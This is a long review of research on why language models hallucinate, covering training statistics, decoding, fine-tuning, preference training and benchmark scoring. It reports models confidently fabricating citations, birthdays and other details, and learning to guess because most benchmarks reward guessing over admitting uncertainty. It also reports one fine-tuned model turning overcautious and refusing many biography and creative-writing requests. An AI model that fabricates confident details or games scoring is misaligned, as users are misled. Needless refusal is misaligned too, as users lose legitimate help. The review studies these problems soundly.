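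When a model gives probability to statements it never saw in training, most of that probability will likely fall on false ones, whether the model spreads it over many statements or concentrates it on one. True statements are rare among the unseen ones, and the model has no basis for picking them out. If no more than one unseen statement in a million could be true, then with 99% probability at least 99.99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. Giving up calibration therefore doesn't reduce these errors unless the model also stops saying anything new.

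This depends on the assumption, which Das and Srivastava take from Kalai and Vempala, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The assumption is reasonable for the 365 possible birthdays of an unknown person. It fails for sums, where a model can work out answers it has never seen. It also fails when one statement names a day and another names a decade, because the decade is much more likely to be right. The theory therefore leaves out the difference in likelihood that would let a model be truthful by being vague.

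### Tests on small models

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the singleton prediction by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. Their simplest models were bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, and the theorem subtracts it, so a slope of one half does not contradict the theorem.

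They also fine-tuned four older language models on 10,000 artificial biographies, with singleton rates ranging from 15.5% to 99.8%. Fewer singletons again meant fewer false statements. They then deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. For T5-small, trained on data with 27.65% singletons, repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training cut false statements by roughly 40%. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about where it was before the repetition, but would have kept improving slightly without it.

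The intervention was less effective on the models most like today's chatbots. The two GPT-2 models, which generate text with a single network as most chatbots do, made more false statements when Miao and Kearns repeated examples late in training, and 8–10% fewer when they repeated them early. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition works by shifting probability towards facts the model has learned well. If so, the model makes fewer errors by returning to familiar facts, without becoming vaguer about unfamiliar ones. They warn that the model may bring up the repeated facts too often.

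Das and Srivastava repeated the film experiment and found that the rate of innovation exactly matched the rate of false statements. They then trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews, and the two rates stayed close. But in that experiment, a person and four language models judged only whether each output could pass as a review, so the result is more about nonsense than false facts.

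### Facts that a model has seen many times

According to the singleton theory, models should have little trouble with published references. Even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes, so few references should be singletons. Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical need for models to invent references, though models clearly do. They suggested limited capacity as one possible cause, because a model's parameters must store much more than article titles.

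Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, developed this idea into a theorem. In their set-up, training shows the model every true fact, and every other claim is false. The model must give each claim a confidence score, but it has limited memory for facts. Guo and Li proved that when true facts are rare, the model minimizes its loss by giving high confidence to every fact and the same high confidence to some falsehoods, rather than by forgetting some facts or becoming unsure about all of them.

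A model that accepts every true fact needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact to limit these false positives to a fraction ε of falsehoods. Accepting only one falsehood in a thousand takes about 10 bits per fact, and one in a million takes about 20. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays, so at one in a thousand the model would still accept a wrong date for about one person in three. Guo and Li found the predicted pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones fine-tuned on ISBNs (book identification numbers). Their theorem concerns confidence in a given claim, so it explains why a model can be as confident in a false detail as in a true one, but not why it writes a detail at all.

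Form and facts also compete for the same memory. Guo and Li argue that training favours structured knowledge such as grammar because it reduces the loss more. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) formalises the competition and shows that the more information a model uses to learn rules, the less it has left for facts that no rule can supply. In the paper's experiments, more complex rules could increase the capacity a model needed to tell individual facts from falsehoods, and larger models eased the conflict. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) combines two sources of error in one bound: guesses about facts that were missing from the data and distorted memories of facts that were present. For references, distorted memory seems the more likely source, which fits Naser's finding that near misses are much more common than references that resemble no real work.

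### Doubt that stays inside the model

If a base model copies how specific its sources were, it should also copy how often they expressed doubt. In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested this on eight base models. They trained one themselves, with 318 million parameters, on 1.56 billion tokens of Classical Chinese. The others were four sizes of GPT-2, trained on English web pages, and three Japanese models.

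The researchers first tested whether the models' perplexity differed between real and invented history. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is higher for text that a model predicts less well. The Classical Chinese model had an average perplexity of 31.3 on 92 descriptions of real events and 74.7 on 92 descriptions of invented ones. Its perplexity was highest, at 132.8, on 92 descriptions that added a fictional act to a real event, such as one in which the poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination of 1057 and presents the art of flying. Invented events also had significantly higher perplexity than real ones in all four GPT-2 models and the largest Japanese model, but not in the two smaller Japanese models.

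Chen and colleagues then asked questions inside and outside the models' knowledge and counted expressions of doubt, such as "I don't know" and "perhaps".

| Models | Doubt on known topics | Doubt on unknown topics |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese (one model) | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| English GPT-2 (four models) | 2.7% to 5.7% | 3.7% to 4.7% |
| Japanese (three models) | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 0.7% |

No model produced significantly more expressions of doubt on unknown topics than on known ones. The Classical Chinese model produced fewer, probably because officials in the old texts often begin a confident answer with a polite formula such as "this foolish minister does not know". The Japanese models' training data included Wikipedia, where expressions of doubt are rare. Given the words "The population of Mars is approximately", the largest GPT-2 model continued with 6.6 billion people and a density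 of 4.16 per square kilometre.

The study supports the idea that expressions of doubt in a base model's text follow the conventions of its corpus, but doesn't settle it. Chen and colleagues counted keywords and used only 30 English and 10 Japanese questions. The Classical Chinese figures come from seven stages of one training run, so the difference between them is only suggestive. All eight models are tiny by current standards.

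High perplexity on an invented event also doesn't show that a model can detect gaps in its knowledge, because perplexity measures how surprising the prompt is, not how uncertain the model is about its answer. Other researchers have tested this more directly by comparing base models' probabilities with how often their sampled answers are right.

### Base models that would not err

A base model could in principle avoid false statements. A perfect predictor, whose probabilities equalled those of the source text, would produce no errors if the source contained none. Kalai and colleagues accept this but point out that such a model would need a prohibitive amount of training data. In the birthday example, it would need the birthday of every person in the source text, including those mentioned only in documents outside the training set. A model that only repeated training documents word for word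 would also avoid errors, but it would predict text very poorly because it would give no probability to any new sentence.

A model that answers everything with "I don't know" makes no errors either. The theorems allow for this because its δ is large, which brings the lower bound on its error rate to zero or below. But the training objective rules such a model out. In the birthday example, a model that never names a day has an infinite loss, and even one that names a day 10% of the time has a much higher loss than one that copies the corpus. Kalai and Vempala therefore say their result does not make hallucination inevitable. Post-training can reduce it by moving the model away from the probabilities that best predict text.

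A more practical suggestion is to add many statements of "I don't know" to the training corpus, which would help to some extent. If half of the sentences about births were abstentions or vague statements, the model in the example would name a wrong day about 50% of the time instead of 90%. But the model would abstain as often as its sources did on similar questions, whether or not it had memorised the answer. It could abstain on a memorised birthday and still make up others. Kalai and colleagues allow for ample abstentions in the training data, and their bounds still hold for the questions the source text answers.

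Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to break off a sentence with "actually never mind, I have no idea", because published text seldom contains such retractions. Classical Chinese has plenty of set phrases for not knowing, but Chen and colleagues' model used them more often on topics it knew. An author who writes "I don't know" is describing a gap in their own knowledge. Examples that teach a model when to abstain would have to match the gaps in the model's knowledge, and text that people wrote before the model existed can do that only by chance.

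## How word-by-word generation turns a guess into a consistent account

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate procedure called decoding uses those probabilities to produce text. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply in the form DD-MM and only if it knew. It replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though Kalai was born in autumn. Random sampling would explain why the dates differed, but all three were exact. The decoding method can affect how often a model gives an exact answer instead of a vague one.

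### How decoding picks a word

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Decoding converts the scores into probabilities with a setting called the temperature, T:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ/T) / Σₘ exp(lₘ/T)

Here lᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are the ones the model learned in training. Lower temperatures favour tokens that are already likely. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) states that the top token's probability approaches 1 as the temperature nears zero, and that all tokens become equally likely at very high temperatures.

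Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which is what "temperature zero" means. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, samples from the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 samples only from the first three.

### The likeliest next word and the likeliest answer

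Suppose a model is writing about a little-known engineer. After "was born", it gives "on" a probability of 0.7 and "in the nineteenth century" a probability of 0.3, counting that phrase as one step. After "on", it gives each of the 365 days of the year the same probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its steps' probabilities, so each date has a probability of 0.7 × 1/365, or about 0.002. The vague answer, at 0.3, is about 156 times as probable as any single date.

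Greedy decoding compares only 0.7 with 0.3, so it writes "on" and then has to write a date. The table shows what other methods would do, assuming the engineer was born in the nineteenth century.

| Decoding method | Names a date | Names a wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 2 | 60.4% | 60.3% |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70.0% | 69.8% |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84.5% | 84.3% |
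| Nucleus sampling with p = 0.6 | 100% | 99.7% |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 99.7% |
| Choosing the most probable whole answer | 0% | 0% |

In this example, lowering the temperature, which makes the output less random, makes false statements more common. The model starts a date more often, but the 365 possible days remain equally likely.

Greedy decoding fails to give the most probable whole answer when the exact opening is the more likely next word but the vague answer is more probable than any single exact answer. If q is the probability of "on" and m is the probability of the most likely date after it, this means that q > 0.5 and q × m < 1 − q. When q is 0.7, the second condition holds if m is below about 0.43. A model that has learned the birthday will usually give it a higher probability than that, so the exact date is also the most probable whole answer. If the vague opening is the more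 likely next word, greedy decoding gives the vague answer.

In real sentences, the first word may not determine how exact the answer will be, since "in" could lead to "in 1879" or to "in the nineteenth century". A vague answer can also have many wordings. If 200 equally likely phrases shared the 0.3, each would have a probability of 0.0015, and the most probable string would be a date rather than a vague phrase. A fair comparison has to add up the probabilities of all the wordings that mean the same thing.

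In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison by sampling several answers to each question and grouping them by meaning. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated. For example, when 70% of a model's samples shared one meaning, that meaning was right about 70% of the time. They theorize, but have only partly proved, that this happens when a model can easily predict how likely it is to end up at each answer before it writes anything. If so, when a base model writes "on", it may already have the information that no particular date is likely, but greedy decoding doesn't use that information.

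### Why the parts of an answer fit together

The probability of each new token depends on all the tokens before it, including those the model has just written. Nothing in the text marks an earlier word as a guess. If a model invents an author whose name is common in sleep research, titles about sleep become more probable, and such a title makes certain journals more probable. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the same effect when "Lion King" appears in the text and strengthens the association with "Elton John".

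The model learned these dependencies from real references, whose parts do belong together. It can therefore produce a matching set of details without having seen the paper. Consider a made-up reference in APA style: "Henderson, J. R. (2016). Sleep loss and binge eating in adolescents. *International Journal of Eating Disorders*, 49(3), 214–221." One would expect the uncertainty to be distributed roughly like this:

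| Part | Expected uncertainty | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Hender" | High | Thousands of surnames could start a reference |
| "son" | Very low | Few other endings fit |
| Initials | High | The surname says little about them |
| Commas and brackets | Very low | The citation style fixes them |
| Year | Low for "20", higher for "16" | Most papers on the topic are recent, but many years are possible |
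| Title | Highest at the first words | The request limits the topic, and set phrases such as "binge eating" complete themselves |
| Journal | Low after the first few words | Few journal names fit the topic and the opening words |
| Volume | Low if the model has learned the journal's numbering | The year determines the volume |
| First page | High | Nothing earlier in the reference determines it |
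| Last page | Moderate | It has to be slightly higher than the first page |

Researchers measure this uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when one token is certain and highest when all tokens are equally likely. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) reports that only a minority of tokens have high entropy and that word endings are often among the most predictable. Its measurements come from step-by-step reasoning, not from references.

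The accuracy of each field in a reference gives a rough check on the table. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write 108,000 references on computer science topics from memory. When asked for fifteen references at a time, the models got the authors right in 3% to 13% of cases, the title in 11% to 40% and the year in 22% to 41%. Authors were the least accurate field in every model. Linardon and colleagues found author lists much more reliable, but they looked only at references to real works. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) reports that models given the title of a real paper with at most two citations failed to identify its authors more than 98% of the time.

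Chen and colleagues found that citation style made no significant difference. This result may not show whether field order matters, because the models entered every reference into a form with the same five fields.

A form can also require more detail than a model has. In *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a model supplied publication dates for 50 papers in a database that stores full dates. It usually gave the right year but filled in 1 January as the day. It left the DOI blank for 38 papers, and the 12 DOIs it supplied were all wrong.

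*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented citations with author lists that recombine surnames from the right research field and titles that nearly paraphrase real ones. Each part looks correct alone, but no publication matches the combination. *GhostCite* (2026) supports Naser's finding that invented references vary more between runs than real ones, with an average stability of at most 0.23, compared with up to 0.58 for real references.

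Errors in related fields of a citation also tend to occur together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, asked three models with web search for the bibliographic records of 931 papers. Some errors affected a single field, such as a wrong number. In other records the author, title and venue were all wrong because the model had substituted a different entry. Conditioning on an early mistake would produce this pattern, but so would a search that returned the wrong paper.

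### Why an invented detail soon looks certain

Once a model has written "Hender", the token "son" may have a probability close to 1. This is the probability that a surname beginning with "Hender" continues with "son", not the probability that someone called Henderson wrote the paper. A high average probability across the reference can therefore hide one or two tokens where the model was guessing.

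Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, measured this in four open models, using answers where people had marked the unsupported words. Their metric was AUC, the chance that a measure ranks a random invented token above a random genuine one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy scored nearly 0.8 on the first token of an invented passage, but only slightly above 0.5 on later tokens. The first-token signal also varied a lot between answers. The models were summarising or answering from documents they were given, so the figures may differ for facts recalled from memory.

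Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found the same pattern in long answers from memory. In the Qwen3 family of open models, entropy jumped at the start of an unsupported claim and fell by half within one token. The model's disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to fall by half. *HalluEntity* (2025) reports a similar change over whole sentences, with models less confident in the first few words and overconfident later.

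### When one error leads to another

An early error can make a model assert things that it would reject if asked separately. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, tested this on ChatGPT and GPT-4 with 1,500 yes/no questions about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any working. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime, then justified this by claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. (The product is 9685.)

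Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim from these explanations in a new conversation. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The correct answer to each check was "No", so a bias towards answering "No" would inflate these figures. Still, the GPT-4 example is hard to explain as a gap in knowledge, since the model correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677.

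Invented references are different because the model has no stored facts about a nonexistent paper that could contradict the journal or page numbers it gives. In both cases, the model generates later text to fit what it has already written, whether or not it could have detected the error.

Current models also make more errors later in an answer. Chakrabarti studied eleven open models and had another model check their claims on the web. On one set of open-domain questions, 11% of the largest Qwen3 model's claims at the start of an answer were unsupported, and this rate rose by 153% in relative terms by the end. The smallest Qwen3 model's rate started at 63% and rose by only 14%, partly because a rate that high has less room to grow. The largest model was still far more accurate overall, with 75% of its claims supported, compared with 37% for the smallest.

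An unsupported claim also made the next claim more likely to be unsupported, by a factor of 1.08 in the smallest model and 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Chakrabarti reduced the influence of topic difficulty by comparing claims within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims. But difficulty can vary within an answer, and two neighbouring claims may concern the same obscure detail.

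Another experiment changed the models' next-token probabilities wherever they diverged sharply from a stronger model's. This reduced later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. Chakrabarti takes this as evidence that decoding itself causes the errors to compound. But the adjustment uses the stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

Lists show a similar decline. In the study by Chen and colleagues, accuracy was highest for the first two references and then dropped sharply. All nine models got fewer references entirely right when asked for fifteen than when asked for five. For one Qwen3 model, the share of correct titles fell from 55% to 34%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models run out of well-memorized papers. That would lead to more errors in longer lists even if earlier errors had no effect on later ones.

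In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) studied three-turn conversations. Error rates rose in later turns on legal, medical and research questions. Models repeated between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from their first research answers, so most of the later wrong references were new. In coding conversations the error rate fell, probably because users' requests became narrower. Invention tends to increase with length and position, but it also depends on what the user asks next.

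### Whether temperature zero removes confabulation

Earlier research gave good reasons to reduce randomness. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had base models continue a given sentence, then counted the names in the continuation that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. When the given sentence was true, the largest model's error rate was 33.3% with nucleus sampling and 20.9% with greedy decoding. But the greedy text was very repetitive (one continuation gave the same sentence about American lung cancer diagnoses three times), so part of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer new names.

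To avoid the repetition, Lee and colleagues proposed factual-nucleus sampling, which becomes less random as a sentence goes on:

pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the position in the sentence, λ sets how fast p shrinks, and ω is the lowest value it can reach. With p and λ both at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, p falls from 0.9 to 0.3 by the twelfth token and resets at the next sentence. In a smaller model, this cut the error rate from 52.4% to 42.1%, close to the 39.9% of greedy decoding but with much less repetition. The idea is that "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false until the model adds "a Lutheran minister". In the birthday example, though, the word "on" comes early and cannot itself be false, but it commits the model to a date, so reducing randomness afterwards only affects which date it picks.

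Models also made errors under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. The largest model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks. Both are American novelists who write similar books.

Temperature makes almost no difference to how often recent large models hallucinate. On questions chosen to be hard, Fan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1, while GLM-4.7 had rates of 77.1% and 77.5%. *Grounded Optimization* (2026), which tested GPT-4.1-nano on rewriting personal documents, reports slightly fewer detected errors at higher temperatures, but the difference is well within random variation. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), however, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B described molecules with less factual consistency as the temperature rose from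 0.1 to 0.9.

These results make sense if temperature affects known and unknown facts differently. If a model gives the correct year a probability of 0.9, sampling at temperature 1 picks a wrong year one time in ten, and greedy decoding (temperature zero) never does. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, greedy decoding gives the same wrong day each time. It prevents errors only where the right answer was the most likely at each step. Elsewhere the model still confabulates, and the repeated answer may look more reliable than it is.

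### How much writing one word at a time matters

Kalai and colleagues argue against blaming hallucinations on word-by-word prediction. They say it is no more significant in language models than in people, who also speak one word at a time. Any set of probabilities over whole texts also determines the probability of each next word. In the birthday example, a system that picked a complete answer at once, using the same probabilities, would still name a date 70% of the time.

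This argument holds for sampling at temperature 1, where generating one token at a time adds no errors. It doesn't cover greedy decoding or low temperatures, which change the probabilities at each step and can turn a 70% chance of naming a date into a certainty. Kalai and colleagues also leave out the computation needed to find an answer. Zhang and colleagues point out that the networks behind chatbots cannot answer sufficiently hard questions about prime numbers in a single step, so a model that starts with "No" has answered before doing the reasoning that could justify it. When they told the models to think step by step, errors fell to 10% or less on questions about prime numbers and to zero on questions about senators. Higher temperatures did not reduce errors.

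Zhang and colleagues suggested beam search as another remedy, but could not test it on OpenAI's models. Beam search develops several partial answers at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. In the birthday example, a beam search with two partial answers would keep both "on" and "in the nineteenth century", and the vague answer would have the highest total probability at the next step.

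A person who starts to say "on" can stop before the date, and a model that writes out its reasoning first has a similar chance to reconsider. This can expose a false factorisation, but it can't supply a birthday the model never learned. The benefit also varies between models. In tests by Fan and colleagues, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's average rate from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one.

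Decoding therefore seems to explain the consistency of a confabulation better than its specificity. The model in the example gives "on" a probability of 0.7 before decoding because its training text usually names a day. Decoding can strengthen that tendency, and later words then fit the guess. A model that gave "on" a probability of 0.2 when it lacked the date would usually give the vague answer at any ordinary temperature, and always under greedy decoding.

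## How fine-tuning and grading reward a specific guess

A base model gives exact dates because the people who wrote its training text usually did. Post-training could change this by teaching the model to name a decade, or say it doesn't know, when it hasn't learned the date. But the example answers used in post-training often contain facts the model never learned, and most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know".

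### Example answers with facts the model lacks

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers written by people or by other models. An example answer about a minor composer might give the year of her first opera. If the base model never learned that year, training on that answer still rewards it for giving a year.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether such examples do harm. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using different prompts and both greedy and random decoding. They classed a question as unknown if none of the answers was right, as happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on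 equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown questions, and tested it on other questions.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown examples did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it answered fewer test questions correctly. A simple formula fitted the results well:

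accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

By this formula, a model that has learned only known examples scores about 44%, and one that has learned only unknown examples scores about 29%. Training on unknown examples also damaged existing knowledge. On questions the base model had reliably answered, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The harm extended to types of question not in the training set.

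In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed that when a model can't work out the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, it learns their typical answer instead, and later gives this "blind guess" when asked an unfamiliar question. They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. When the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, the model's answers to unfamiliar test questions moved towards an even split between B and C.

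They then used open trivia questions to test whether the "I don't know" answers in training have to match the gaps in a model's knowledge. One model was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it did the same with unfamiliar test questions. Another was trained on "I don't know" answers equally often, but for random questions. It abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

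Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and replaced the answers to those questions with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all test questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%.

These labels can go out of date. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) points out that a fine-tuning set is fixed, but what a model knows changes during training and differs between models. Training a model to say "I don't know" about a fact it knows teaches it to express uncertainty it doesn't have.

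### Removing the unknown details

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, applied the same idea to longer answers. They broke the answers in a public set of 3,468 conversations into separate claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim. If the base model couldn't consistently recall a claim, another model rewrote the answer without it, leaving only details that the base model could have supplied itself. About a fifth of the factual claims failed this test.

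In the main test, the models wrote biographies of 500 people. After ordinary fine-tuning, a small Qwen3 model refused 4 of the requests, and Wikipedia supported 36.0% of its claims. After training on the rewritten answers, it refused 252 requests, and Wikipedia supported 56.2% of its claims. Supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561, while unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The model also became too cautious elsewhere, refusing 30 of 541 prompts in a test of following instructions. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing.

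Another experiment varied the share of known claims in the training answers but kept the prompts and the number of refusals (302) the same.

| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies refused, out of 500 | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This suggests that unknown details in the other answers can cancel out the effect of the refusals. However, the training answers also differed in length, from an average of 16.5 claims in the first set to 12.6 in the last, and Becker and colleagues ran this experiment on only one base model.

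### Habit or forgetting

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 2024 result but explained it differently. They taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on a million realistic names reduced the model's accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points. Training on the codes never reduced it by more than 4 points, though the model learned just as many new facts.

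Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the damage occurs because new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. After learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for example, the model may place Milan there too. If the damage came from a habit of answering without knowledge, both kinds of name should have caused it. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes related evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the damage from about 15 points to 2 by penalising the model when its output probabilities moved away from those of an earlier copy, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

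The two explanations cover different errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted an error as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, so they measured forgetting. Interference can explain why a model gets Milan wrong, but not why it names a country for a place it never knew. The changes in abstention that Kang and Becker found are better evidence about places the model never knew, and they suggest a learned habit.

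### What raters and reward models prefer

Developers usually follow supervised fine-tuning with preference training, in which people, or a model used in their place, choose the better of two answers. Developers then either train a reward model to predict these choices and use its scores to train the assistant, or train the assistant on the choices directly. The best-known direct method is direct preference optimization (DPO).

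Fine-tuning on raters' preferences could reward invented details that raters don't check. Suppose one answer gives a made-up date, "10 March 1879", and the other correctly says "in the 1870s". Raters who look up the date will choose the second answer. If the others all choose the first because it looks more informative, the invented date wins most comparisons when fewer than half of the raters check.

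It therefore matters how strongly raters prefer exact answers when they don't check them, but the evidence is indirect. Yona and colleagues discuss the view that users prefer decisive answers, and that this is partly why models trained on human feedback sound decisive, but they treat it as a possible objection to their proposals rather than as a measured effect. They reply that a model can express doubt about one date or one line of code without hedging the whole answer.

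Reward models can also lack the relevant knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether answers were correct. When all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the reward model tended to score unfamiliar answers as correct, including false ones. When they were all false, it tended to score unfamiliar answers as false, including correct ones. Scores that were too high did more harm in later training than scores that were too low. Reward models designed to avoid overrating unfamiliar answers led to more accurate biographies and plot summaries.

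Other evidence suggests that preference training can reduce guessing. Becker and colleagues tested successive public versions of OLMo 3, an open model. After supervised fine-tuning, it refused 9 of the 500 biography requests, and 30.7% of its claims were supported. After DPO, it refused 200, and 45.7% of its claims were supported. After a final stage of reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers, it refused 229, and 51.8% of its claims were supported. On a second set of 500 subjects, which included places and technical topics, refusals rose only from 7 to 29, and the supported share hardly changed.

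Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that preference training reduces conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters may recognise a popular myth more easily than a wrong birthday, so the improvement may not extend to invented details. None of these studies compared answers that differed only in how exact or how hedged they were, so they don't show how much raters' preferences contribute to specificity.

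### Why a guess scores better than an honest gap

Developers use test scores to choose training data, methods and models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. An answer with probability p of being right therefore has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues compare two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that answers "I don't know" when uncertain.

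A penalty for errors changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points and abstaining costs nothing, the expected score of answering is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only when:

p > L/(1 + L)

If a wrong answer loses 1 point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, the threshold rises to 75% and 90%. For a guessed birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, even a penalty of a hundredth of a point makes abstaining the better choice.

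Kang and colleagues showed that models learn from such incentives. They trained models by reinforcement learning, with 2 points for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the models increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0, they increasingly abstained, since answering then had a higher expected score only if the chance of being correct was above 60%.

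### When a true but vague answer earns nothing

Penalties for errors encourage abstention, but not necessarily vaguer answers. Suppose a test asks for the engineer's full date of birth, and there is a 90% chance that it falls in the 1870s, with every day of the decade equally likely. The table shows the expected score of four answers under three scoring rules.

| Answer | Full date or nothing | Vague truth scores 0, error costs 1 | Vague truth scores 0.5, error costs 1 |
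|---|---|---|---|
| "10 March 1879" | 0.0002 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| "1879" | 0 | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| "The 1870s" | 0 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first rule rewards the answer that is almost certainly false. The second favours abstaining, so the user doesn't learn that the engineer was probably born in the 1870s. Only the third, which gives partial credit, makes naming the decade the best answer.

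The second rule closely resembles the scoring in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall developed at the testing company Artificial Analysis. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton. The test grades "25" as partially correct, which earns no points but avoids the penalty for a wrong answer such as "28.0". When Artificial Analysis reports plain accuracy, "25" counts the same as "28.0".

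### What popular tests reward

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations used by four leaderboards in 2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for saying "I don't know". The nine included GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests models on real software problems.

The exception was WildBench, in which other models grade responses to real user requests on a 10-point scale. Under its instructions, a response gets 3 or 4 points if it doesn't meaningfully help the user, and 5 or 6 if it is fair but has problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. An "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues also cite evidence that model graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

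Leaderboards have changed somewhat since then. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Artificial Analysis dropped the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro from version 4.0 of its main index and added AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors. But AA-Omniscience is one part of a broad index, and a model could still gain more by guessing on the other tests.

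### Telling the model what an error costs

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question itself. A model could then guess in an exam that rewards guessing and abstain where errors are penalized. They tried this on four leading models with the SimpleQA questions.

They also tested a simple safeguard in which the model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The first two columns of results show the safeguard's effect when the question included no scoring rule. The last column shows the average score when the question included a rule equivalent to losing one point for each error.

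| Model | Correct, without → with safeguard | Wrong, without → with safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1, without → with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.46 → 0.55 |
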